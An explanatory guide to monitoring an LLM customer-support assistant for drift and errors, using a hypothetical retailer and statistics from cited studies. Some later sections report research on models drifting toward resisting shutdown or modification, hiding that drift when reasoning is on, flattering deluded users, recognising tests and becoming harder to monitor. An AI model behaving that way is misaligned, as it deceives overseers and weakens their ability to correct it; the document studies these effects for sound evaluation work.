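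A simpler check confirms that each cited document exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that an investment fund uses to examine companies. The assistant reproduced the identifiers of its sources correctly in 99% of cases, but human graders found that 12% to 20% of its sentences, depending on the subject, contained something that the cited sources didn't support.

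*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested one of the fuller checks, a specially trained model, on 2,700 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The model flagged 78.5% of the answers that contained such a passage (740 of 943) and 10% of those that did not (176 of 1,757), so about 81% of its flags were correct. This was the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output.

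Finding the faulty claim inside an answer was harder. A second model checked each claim in the flagged answers. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to the human markings, but only 40% of its flags were correct.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a test set with source documents of up to 94,000 characters for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. An LLM judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of its flags were correct. Those figures and its overall accuracy of 75% imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. Newer judges may do better. All the detectors did worse on documents of more than 5,000 characters, so the retailer may get better results by giving the judge one paragraph of the returns policy at a time.

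Their results also show that a validator can do much better on deliberate errors than on natural ones. One detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on errors that a model had written on instruction, but 0.663 on errors that models had made naturally. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. If the retailer tests its validator by inserting false prices into good answers, it will probably overestimate the catch rate, so it should use real mistakes from its own logs.

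### Safety classifiers and LLM judges

A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful text, such as threats, instructions for self-harm or personal data. It scores each answer in each category, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an answer is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but raises more false alarms. A pass means only that the answer didn't look enough like the harmful examples the classifier learned from.

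The retailer's most dangerous answers may look nothing like those examples. A general safety classifier will almost certainly pass "Yes, your heater is safe to use" even when the heater is under recall, because the sentence is polite and has no alarming words. The retailer needs a rule that checks every product in a safety question against the recall list. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing classifiers with both ordinary and hostile inputs, and warn that someone may get past a classifier over several steps even if it stops each simple attack.

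An LLM judge can grade answers against a rubric, which is a written grading standard. The retailer could use one to check whether an answer addresses the customer's question and whether it leaves out an important condition. Badagi and colleagues advise using a separate rubric for each quality and making some of them mandatory. An answer that scores 5 out of 5 for relevance, tone and completeness but 1 for factual accuracy still averages 4, so a low accuracy score should fail an answer whatever its average.

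Judges can pass bad answers and fail good ones. In Martinon and colleagues' study, people found that 32% of the answers about information technology were free of irrelevant material, while the judge put the figure about twice as high. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three judges grade the 176 clean answers that their detector had wrongly flagged, and the judges accepted only 26%, 22% and 2%. These were unusually hard cases, since one model had already got them wrong, but the results show how much judges can differ. Human grades can help correct a judge's average, but the judge's verdict on any single answer remains doubtful.

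### When to check and what to do after a failure

A check before delivery can stop a wrong answer, but it makes the customer wait. A check on the whole answer also can't finish until the text is complete, which is a problem for assistants that display text as the model writes it. A check after delivery can use a slower and better judge, but by then the customer has read the answer and the retailer can only send a correction.

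If an answer fails a check before delivery, the retailer can have the model try again, repair the text, block it, or pass the question to a member of staff. Using staff is the safest choice for serious matters but expensive for everything else. At three minutes each, the 4,000 answers that the retailer's validator flags would take staff 200 hours a week, including 120 hours on answers that were correct.

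Repairing an output can introduce new errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported claims with rewriting them. All three judges found that deletion removed more of the unsupported material, but it kept 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. The system also edited 83.5% of the clean answers that had reached it by mistake. Such edits can make a correct answer wrong. For example, a validator might wrongly decide that the condition in "You can return the coat within 30 days if the tags are still on" has no support and delete it.

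A repaired output can also pass the validator without being what the user asked for. In 45 of Hedayati Pirouzan's circuits, automatic repair raised the share that passed the structural check from 40% to 84%, but the share with the components the user had requested rose only from 67% to 71%. When a design called for a type of part that the system didn't have, it reported an error instead of substituting a similar one. The retailer should treat an unknown product code the same way, because replacing it with the nearest real code would produce an answer that passes but describes the wrong product.

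The retailer also has to decide what happens when the validator itself breaks or takes too long. A system that fails open sends the answer unchecked. One that fails closed holds it back. During a one-hour outage the assistant would give about 300 answers, of which 12 would be wrong. Failing open would let all 12 through instead of the usual two or three. Failing closed would keep 300 customers waiting. Neither is right for every subject:

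| Subject | When to check | If the answer fails | If the validator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls and safety | Before delivery | Pass to staff | Hold the answer |
| Refunds and returns | Before delivery | Retry once, then pass to staff | Hold the answer |
| Parcel tracking and opening hours | Rules before delivery, LLM judge afterwards | Retry once, then block and link to the help page | Send it and record it as unchecked |

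The log needs a separate "unchecked" entry for outputs the validator did not check. Mulakkayala and colleagues note that when part of a system doesn't load, the records can look just as they would if it had loaded and found no work. If the retailer recorded a pass whenever the validator returned no result, a week in which the validator was completely broken would look like a week without errors.

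### Why retries hide deterioration

Retries work well for occasional format errors, so they can hide a growing problem. Suppose 2% of the assistant's first attempts fail the schema check, and the system allows three attempts per request. If each attempt fails independently, the share of requests that fail all three times is 0.02³, or less than one answer a week. If a change to the model raises the first-attempt failure rate to 10%, the final failure rate becomes 0.10³, or 0.1%, which is about 50 answers a week. A report of final results would still show 99.9% success, although first-attempt failures had risen from 1,000 to 5,000 a week.

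The gap can be much larger in practice. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on writing data in a compact alternative to JSON. For invoices, none of the first attempts were correct, but 52.4% of the final results were. Because the final result alone hides first-attempt failures, the retailer should log the result of the first attempt before any repair, along with the number of attempts and the final result. Constrained decoding also hides these failures, because it removes format errors even if the model has become much worse at following instructions.

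Retries can also let more wrong answers past the validator. Suppose the assistant always answers a particular question wrongly, in different words each time, and the validator has an 80% chance of catching each version. With three attempts, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.8³, or 51%, so a wrong answer gets through 49% of the time instead of 20%. If the validator rejects an answer for its facts rather than its format, it is safer to retry once at most and then pass the question to a person.

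### Working from flags to errors

Ignoring retries, the retailer's week looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct answers | 2,400 | 45,600 | 48,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 46,000 | 50,000 |

The 8% flag rate is twice the error rate, and only 1,600 of the 4,000 flags (40%) are correct. Of the 46,000 answers that passed, 400 (0.87%) are wrong. This is the error rate in the answers customers receive only if the retailer withholds every flagged answer, and it excludes any errors in the replacements. If the validator records flags only after delivery, customers still receive all 2,000 wrong answers.

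Most of the flags are false alarms because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. A 5% false alarm rate on 48,000 correct answers produces 2,400 false flags, while catching 80% of 2,000 wrong answers produces only 1,600 correct flags. A detector can therefore look much better in published results than it would in use. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' test, 35% of the answers contained unsupported material. If their detector kept its catch rate and false alarm rate at the retailer, where only 4% of answers are wrong, it would raise about 1,570 correct flags and 4,810 false ones. The share of flags that were correct would fall from 81% to about 25%. For the judge that Chen and colleagues tested, it would fall from 60% to about 11%.

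The flag rate combines three quantities:

flag rate = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

With the retailer's figures, the flag rate is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96, or 8%. If the assistant made no errors, the validator would still flag 5% of its answers. A chart of the flag rate over time can show that something has changed, but any of the three quantities could have caused the change.

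The error rate and the validator's catch rate can also change together in a way that leaves the flag rate the same. Suppose a new returns policy doubles the assistant's error rate to 8%. The validator's rules don't cover the new kind of mistake, so its catch rate falls to 42.5%. It now flags 1,700 of the 4,000 wrong answers and 2,300 of the 46,000 correct ones. That makes 4,000 flags, as before, so the flag rate is still 8%. But the number of wrong answers that pass has risen from 400 to 2,300.

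## Testing for drift with a fixed set of prompts

The retailer could have noticed the problem behind that steady 8% by asking the assistant questions with known answers. If the retailer sends the same prompts every week and grades the answers the same way, changes in what customers ask can't affect the results. Any change in the results then comes from the system, the grading or chance, and most of the work is telling these three causes apart.

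### Choosing the prompts and fixing the settings

Suppose the retailer collects 500 prompts. It takes most of them from its logs, replacing personal details but keeping the typing mistakes, and has returns staff write the rest to cover rare but serious subjects such as recalls. Each prompt has a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Questions about orders need test orders whose dates move with the calendar, because otherwise the correct answer to "my parcel was due yesterday" would be different next month.

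The set should include plenty of hard questions. The assistant answers 96% of customers' questions correctly, but suppose it gets only 400 of these 500 right, or 80%. That score is a baseline for detecting changes, not an estimate of live performance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends questions on which the model doesn't start at the top or bottom of the scale, since a model with a perfect score has no room to improve. However, answers to hard questions vary more, which makes small changes harder to detect. In Kaplan's tests, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that started near 95%, but in models that started at 63% to 85%, the change had to be about 6.5 to 11 points.

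The wording of each prompt must stay exactly the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, swapping in synonyms at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for one model and from 9% to 27% for the other. The test should also use the same temperature, length limit and amount of reasoning before each answer every time, set to the values used for customers.

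It is harder to decide whether the test should retrieve documents with the live search step or use saved copies. A test with live search can detect a fault anywhere in the deployed system, while one with saved copies can detect only changes in the model and the prompt. Running both versions helps to find the cause of a drop. If the live score falls and the saved-document score doesn't, the cause is probably the search step or the help pages.

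The grader must also stay the same, which is hard to ensure if it is an LLM judge that its provider may update. The retailer should keep every answer so that a new judge can regrade the old ones. Even if the judge stays the same, its errors make changes look smaller. If it catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, a real increase of 4 points in the error rate appears as (0.80 − 0.05) × 4, or 3 points. Kaplan's argument that a judge's errors cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both dates is therefore right only about a constant bias.

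### The null test and the smallest detectable change

Before comparing results from two dates, the retailer should run all 500 prompts twice with nothing changed. Suppose 11 answers go from right to wrong between the runs and 9 go from wrong to right. Because the system is the same in both runs, the 20 changed grades and the net fall of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy are noise.

This noise would be overwhelming if the test compared the text of the answers instead of their grades. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, nearly every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced new text, even though the models were unchanged.

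Kaplan ran a null test on 40 model configurations, each of which answered every question twice. On one group of questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 10 cases, the intervals would have been too narrow, and the method would have falsely detected drift.

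Two runs on the same afternoon can understate the noise. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A retailer that rents its model can't choose the server, so it should repeat the null test on several days before relying on the baseline.

The null test also shows how small a change the prompt set can detect. If d answers change between two runs of n prompts, the standard error of the net change (its typical size when only chance is at work) is about √d/n. For 20 changes in 500 prompts, that is 0.9 percentage points. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With 20 changed answers, this is 2.5 points, which is slightly too low because a real change in the system changes more answers. With 42 changed answers, it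 is 3.6 points.

Before looking at any results, the retailer should decide how large a fall would matter. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many prompts. Buying a better automatic grader would help much less, because in most of Kaplan's comparisons the model's own randomness caused over 80% of the variability and the grader caused 2% to 16%.

A fixed set of prompts isn't a practical way to measure how often rare failures occur. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. The retailer's severe errors make up 0.04% of answers, so it can't measure their rate this way. It can still include 20 questions about recalled products and investigate every wrong answer.

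A weekly run is a sensible start, with extra runs before and after each planned update. The retailer should compare each run with both the previous week's run and the original baseline. A score that falls by half a point a week will never trigger a week-by-week test, but it will have fallen 5 points after ten weeks.

### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose the June and July runs come out like this:

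| | Right in July | Wrong in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in June | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Wrong in June | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 382 | 118 | 500 |

The score has fallen from 80% to 76.4%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 42 answers that changed. If the system were the same in both months, each of those answers would be as likely to have moved one way as the other, like 42 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

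(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 = 7.7

An unchanged system would produce a value this large only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). An exact calculation with coin tosses gives p ≈ 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.1 to 6.1 points, so the assistant has almost certainly got worse on these prompts, but the retailer knows only roughly by how much.

If the retailer had kept only the totals, 400 and 382, and not the individual results, the usual test for two separate samples would give p ≈ 0.17, which doesn't justify an alarm. That test allows for the possibility that July's questions happened to be harder. Using the same questions in both months removes that possibility and most of the uncertainty.

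McNemar's test can miss a large change when gains and losses balance. If a new model got 40 answers wrong that used to be right and 40 right that used to be wrong, the statistic would be zero, even though 80 answers had changed, against 20 in the null test. In *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating whole deployed systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) suggest reporting the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. An outcome might be to answer, decline or pass the question to a person. They point out that a change isn't necessarily a failure, and that this figure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. The retailer could use the changed outcomes to pick which answers to read first.

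### Why paraphrases count for less

The retailer might reach 500 prompts by writing 100 questions in five wordings each. This is a good way to check whether the assistant handles different phrasing, but it doesn't give 500 independent results. If someone deletes the help page on returning shoes, all five versions of the shoe question may fail together, and McNemar's test would count that one problem as five independent failures.

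The correction is the same as for several answers from one conversation. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, written by another model, and found that the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a factor of three, 500 prompts carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The retailer's statistic of 7.7 would shrink to 2.6, and p would rise to about 0.11.

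A better method is to resample whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and includes all five wordings of each. It calculates the change in the score and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give the confidence interval. Kaplan used 10,000 resamples. Asking one question 50 times has the same limitation as paraphrasing it. Kaplan notes that one well-known study of misaligned models used eight questions, so it had only eight independent pieces of evidence for any single model, however many answers it collected.

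### What "no difference" can hide

Suppose 15 answers go from right to wrong in August and 11 go from wrong to right, a net fall of 0.8 points. McNemar's statistic is 0.6 and p is about 0.43. This result doesn't show that the assistant is unchanged, since a test with too few prompts would miss even a serious decline.

A confidence interval shows how large a decline is consistent with the result. The standard error is about 1.0 point, and the 90% interval runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.9. A 90% interval is conventional here because the retailer tests two claims, that the score hasn't fallen too far and that it hasn't risen too far, each at the 5% level. If the retailer had decided beforehand that only changes of 3 points or more matter, it could report no such change on these prompts. With the same proportions in a set of 100 prompts, the interval would extend to a fall of about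 4.6 points, so the retailer could not rule out a fall of 3 points or more.

The limit has to be chosen before the results are seen, because anyone can find a limit wide enough to fit a result they already know. Kaplan reports limits for every comparison that found no difference, but acknowledges choosing the reference limits after some of the measurements had been made.

### An early comparison and the argument about it

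*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, covering seven kinds of task, including medical exam questions and writing code. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions but improved at questions that require combining several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

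Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the common reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model could score 100% by calling every number prime. They argued that GPT-4 had never been good at the task and had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite". The 51% in the later version fits this reading, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. They also objected that the code test penalised formatting marks around the code, even if the code worked.

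Their objection to the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability is a good one, but the change could still cause harm. A company whose software passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have had a broken product in June, whatever the cause. A fixed prompt set measures behaviour, and someone has to read the answers to learn why the behaviour changed. The set also has to include questions with different correct answers. If the correct answer to every refund question in the retailer's set is yes, an assistant that approves everything gets full marks.

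*ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months and found that it changed in steps. ChatGPT's score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, which might reflect an update. Its score on an emotion recognition test rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. This temporary rise could reflect two updates or ordinary noise, and it is hard to tell which without a null test.

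### Detecting a different model behind the same name

A retailer that rents its model can also test whether the provider is still running the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* frames this as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same as at the first check. The prompts don't need correct answers, so almost any will do. The retailer should send them directly to the provider, without its own instructions and documents, because the test will otherwise also flag the retailer's edits to those.

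Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which judges whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source. It goes like this:

1. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from each source. The two sources might be a trusted copy and a rented model, or one rented model in June and July.
2. A formula called a kernel scores how similar any two answers are. One of their kernels lines up two texts and counts the positions at which they differ.
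3. The tester averages the similarity within the first set, within the second set, and between the two sets.
4. The distance between the sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.

If the average similarity is 0.70 within June's answers, 0.70 within July's and 0.62 between the months, the squared distance is 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.62, or 0.16. If the model hasn't changed, the squared distance should be close to zero. The tester can find out how large a value chance can produce by shuffling the answers between the months many times and recalculating the squared distance each time.

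Some kernels can detect any difference given enough data, but often miss differences in small samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin chose kernels without this guarantee because they expected them to detect more with the few samples a tester can afford.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, for people who have their own copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the rented model and typically 100 from the copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the rented model's answer among them. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that bunch together mean the models differ. A retailer whose provider keeps the model private can't use this test.

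Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks, which found the 37 suspected changes, use less text but more information about each token. Some providers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. Each check sends a short fixed prompt and records these numbers for a single token of output. One token can be enough because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits) usually alter all of a model's parameters, which slightly shifts its probabilities for almost any prompt. The numbers also vary a little from request to request, so the tester needs repeated readings to tell a lasting shift from this variation.

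The method depends on whether the provider returns log-probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the documentation of 11 services, and at least four of the links lead to a page or setting for log-probabilities. If a service doesn't return them, the retailer has to compare texts.

The identity test may be positive only because the provider moved the model to new hardware, since Chauvin and colleagues count changes in hardware and serving software as well as in the model. The test also doesn't cover the retailer's own search step or prompts, so a negative result doesn't rule out problems there. It therefore works best as a cheap hourly check, with the retailer repeating the full set of 500 prompts when the check finds a change.

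### The same model name two months apart

A model's behaviour can change dramatically while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders marked harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

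In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of these conversations through the programming interface, under the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest". They compared the results with conversations that SpiralBench, an existing test project, had run in August from the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was clearly ahead in October.

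The ten-to-one ratio comes from an LLM judge, GPT-5, because nobody graded the August conversations by hand. Two people graded the October conversations and found a smaller imbalance, with helpful behaviour at 5.05 per turn and harmful behaviour at 1.95. The exact ratios are unreliable because there were only 14 conversations at each date. But GPT-4o provides something close to a null test. SpiralBench and then Kirgis and colleagues tested it in the same two rounds, and it scored about the same both times, so a difference in procedure or in the judge probably doesn't explain the reversal in ChatGPT-5.

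The name itself suggested that the model might change. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so changes are expected. Where a provider offers a name tied to one dated version, the retailer should use that instead.

The study also supports testing the whole deployed system. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 per turn through the programming interface but 7.40 on the ChatGPT website, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. On the website, GPT-4o suggested help mostly near the beginning of a conversation and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end. Single questions can't reveal this timing, so the retailer could add some scripted conversations. It should fix the customer's lines in advance, because a simulated customer who reacts to each answer will take the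 conversation somewhere different every time, and the results won't be comparable.

### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

Everything so far assumes that if a model has changed, its answers to the fixed prompts will change too. Kaplan tested this by changing two open models by known amounts. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't.

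Kaplan fine-tuned versions of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The answers were all correct for some versions, all subtly harmful for others, and a mix of the two in known proportions for the rest. Comparing each version with the same model trained only on correct answers separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. This comparison was needed because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

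There were 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down more access or resources than its task required, and 30 on whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. Another 35 prompts were harmful requests from a public test. None of the prompts were about medicine. A third model classified the answers. When an answer took a clear position, the model's label matched the reviewers' 96% of the time, but the only reviewers were Kaplan, who checked 20 answers, and an AI assistant, which checked 60.

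The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave the acceptable answer on self-interest:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until at least 75% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model with the same parameters had fallen by 30 points at 75%. At that level, it gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Measurements of its internal activity had also moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version.

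With reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval at the 75% level stayed within 3 points of zero, so having too few questions does not fully explain the result. The test correctly found almost no change in the answers, even though the model had changed a great deal.

A little reasoning was enough to remove most of the fall. In a separate run at the 75% level, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence left a fall of about 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing replaced it, though this effect is less certain. Harmful reasoning came before an acceptable answer in under 2% of cases, so Qwen did not seem to be planning something harmful and then writing an innocent answer.

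Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the developer's original safety training take effect. Finally, reasoning moves all the versions towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, although this can't account for a 30-point gap.

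The risk for the retailer is that someone shortens or switches off reasoning to make the assistant faster. Testing with reasoning on is right for the assistant customers use today, but it doesn't predict the answers they would get after that change. Running the set with reasoning both on and off takes little extra effort.

Kaplan's early trials also show that one overall score can hide a large drop on one kind of question. Across seven kinds of question, the fully harmful version's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while its score on self-interest questions fell by about 18. The retailer should likewise compare refunds, deliveries and recalls separately, although each group has fewer prompts, so only larger changes will be detectable.

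The experiment was limited to two small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, which Kaplan made drift by fine-tuning them on just two topics, the second being financial advice. Kaplan didn't test commercial models or ordinary provider updates, so the results can't show how often hidden drift occurs in practice. Most of the mixtures had only one training run. Kaplan ran some of the versions with reasoning on different servers, which could shift a result by up to about 3 points. When Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which may have hidden some of the drift. None of this casts doubt on the gap between −1.2 and −30.4, but it's unknown whether drift would be as thoroughly hidden in larger models.

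### Stale prompts, leaked prompts and models that recognise tests

A fixed set of prompts goes out of date. When the returns period changes from 30 days to 60, every reference answer that mentions 30 days becomes wrong, and an assistant that follows the new policy will seem to have gotten worse. The retailer should correct those answers and regrade the latest saved run, as it would after revising its definition of a wrong answer. The retailer also discontinues products, and after a year the set may not reflect what customers now ask.

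Test prompts can also leak into training data. The provider of a rented model receives every prompt and, depending on its terms, may train on some of them. The score then rises without much benefit to customers, as it does when engineers fix each failed prompt one at a time.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set of prompts and a fresh one. If the assistant's score on the old set rises from 80% to 90% over a year, but it scores 80% on new prompts that staff wrote to the same standard, then probably either the old set has leaked or the team has tuned the assistant to it. Results on fresh prompts can't be paired with earlier results, so the fresh score is less precise. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval around 80% is 3.5 points either way. As a compromise, a team can replace 50 of the 500 prompts each month and compare consecutive months using only the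 450 prompts they share.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two judge models gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others. But Kaplan had no real users' questions for comparison, and did not study models that hide drift on purpose.

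A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) applies this distinction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of its audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct a test score for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

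Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to check whether it has noticed a test, but this may be becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. They are mainly concerned with agents on long tasks, where the monitor is often another model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. If a model can recognise a test without writing that down, searching its reasoning for the word "test" won't detect that.

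A support assistant is probably less likely than a frontier model under audit to treat a question about a late parcel as a test, but the retailer can still make its test prompts hard to recognise. It can send them through the website customers use, at ordinary times of day, from accounts with plausible order histories. It can also mix 100 test prompts with 100 real questions and ask a judge model to sort them. If the judge does no better than chance, the assistant probably can't tell them apart from the wording alone. Staff can also grade the assistant's answers to a random batch of last week's refund questions, then send the same questions again as tests and grade the new answers. If 6% of the original answers were wrong but only 2% of the new ones are, the retailer should find out why before it relies on the fixed set. A test account with a simpler order history would be a more ordinary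 explanation than the model recognising the test.

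## Watching live traffic for drift

A fixed prompt set can only show changes in the answers to its own questions. If customers start asking about a product that none of the retailer's 500 prompts mention, the weekly test score will stay the same however badly the assistant answers them. The retailer's logs hold 50,000 answers a week to real customer questions. Nobody knows which answers are right, so a drift detector that uses the logs has to rely on things software can count.

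### Three kinds of change

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls input drift, as in the earlier example of a postal strike, "covariate shift" if the correct answer to each question stays the same. It uses "concept drift" for cases where the questions stay the same but the correct answers change. For example, if the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the correct answer to "Can I return this after six weeks?" changes from no to yes.

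Dolin and colleagues write about medical prediction models, not language models. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed language model's behaviour can also drift because of changes in the model itself, the search step, the tools or the refusal policy.

Live data often isn't enough to tell the three apart. Suppose the returns period changes and nobody updates the help page. Customers ask the same questions, the assistant gives the same answers at the same length, and the validator checks them against the same outdated page. Every chart stays flat while the assistant gives wrong answers about returns. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes more generally that detectors that look only at inputs can't find concept drift unless the inputs change too.

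A chart can also move in the same way for different reasons. Suppose the validator's flag rate rises from 8% to 8.75%. Any of these would be enough to cause it:

- The assistant's error rate has risen from 4% to 5%.
- The validator's false alarm rate has risen from 5% to about 5.8%, perhaps because someone tightened a rule.
- Customers are asking more about refunds. If the validator flags 16% of refund answers and 6% of the rest, a rise in the refund share from 20% to 27.5% produces exactly this increase, with no change in how the assistant or the validator treats either kind of question.

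The retailer can check the third explanation by recalculating this week's flag rate with the old mix of topics: 0.20 × 16% + 0.80 × 6% = 8%. The change in topics therefore accounts for the whole rise. The retailer would need graded answers to tell the first explanation from the second.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a version of this limit for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even with complete knowledge of the old data, including the correct answers, and of the new inputs, nobody can work out the new accuracy without assuming something about how inputs and correct answers are now related. They also offer a practical way to estimate the new error rate. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the known error rate, then use the share of new cases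 below that threshold as the estimate. In their tests this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but their proof shows that it must fail for some kinds of shift.

### What to count each day

Xie suggests reducing each interaction to a score relevant to reliability or safety, and then monitoring the series of scores. The retailer already logs most of what it needs for this.

| Figure | A problem it might reveal | A harmless reason for the same change |
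|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | Customers need something the help pages don't cover | A sale or a postal strike |
| Length of messages and answers | A new model version cuts answers short | Customers paste in whole emails |
| Refusals | The assistant has become too cautious | More people ask for things it should refuse |
| Flag rate | More wrong answers | A new rule with more false alarms |
| Retries after a failed first attempt | The model follows the format less well | A stricter schema |
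| Tool errors | The assistant sends wrong order numbers | An outage in the order system |
| Escalations to staff | The assistant resolves fewer problems | A more visible "talk to a person" button |

Most of these are simple counts, but identifying the topic usually takes a model. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft runs on an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Engineers can't read customers' requests, so a language model inside the protected environment labels each request by intent, tone, subject, expected output and so on. With a few directly measured properties, such as word count, this gives 21 dimensions. Only the labels leave the environment, and the software totals them every day.

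The labels also contain errors. Levit and colleagues had a model write requests from sets of labels, then had the classifier label those requests. It often labeled rarer emotions, such as curiosity, as "neutral". If the retailer changes the model or prompt that assigns its topic labels, the topic mix may shift overnight even if customers' behavior hasn't changed. The retailer should label a batch of last week's messages with both versions before switching.

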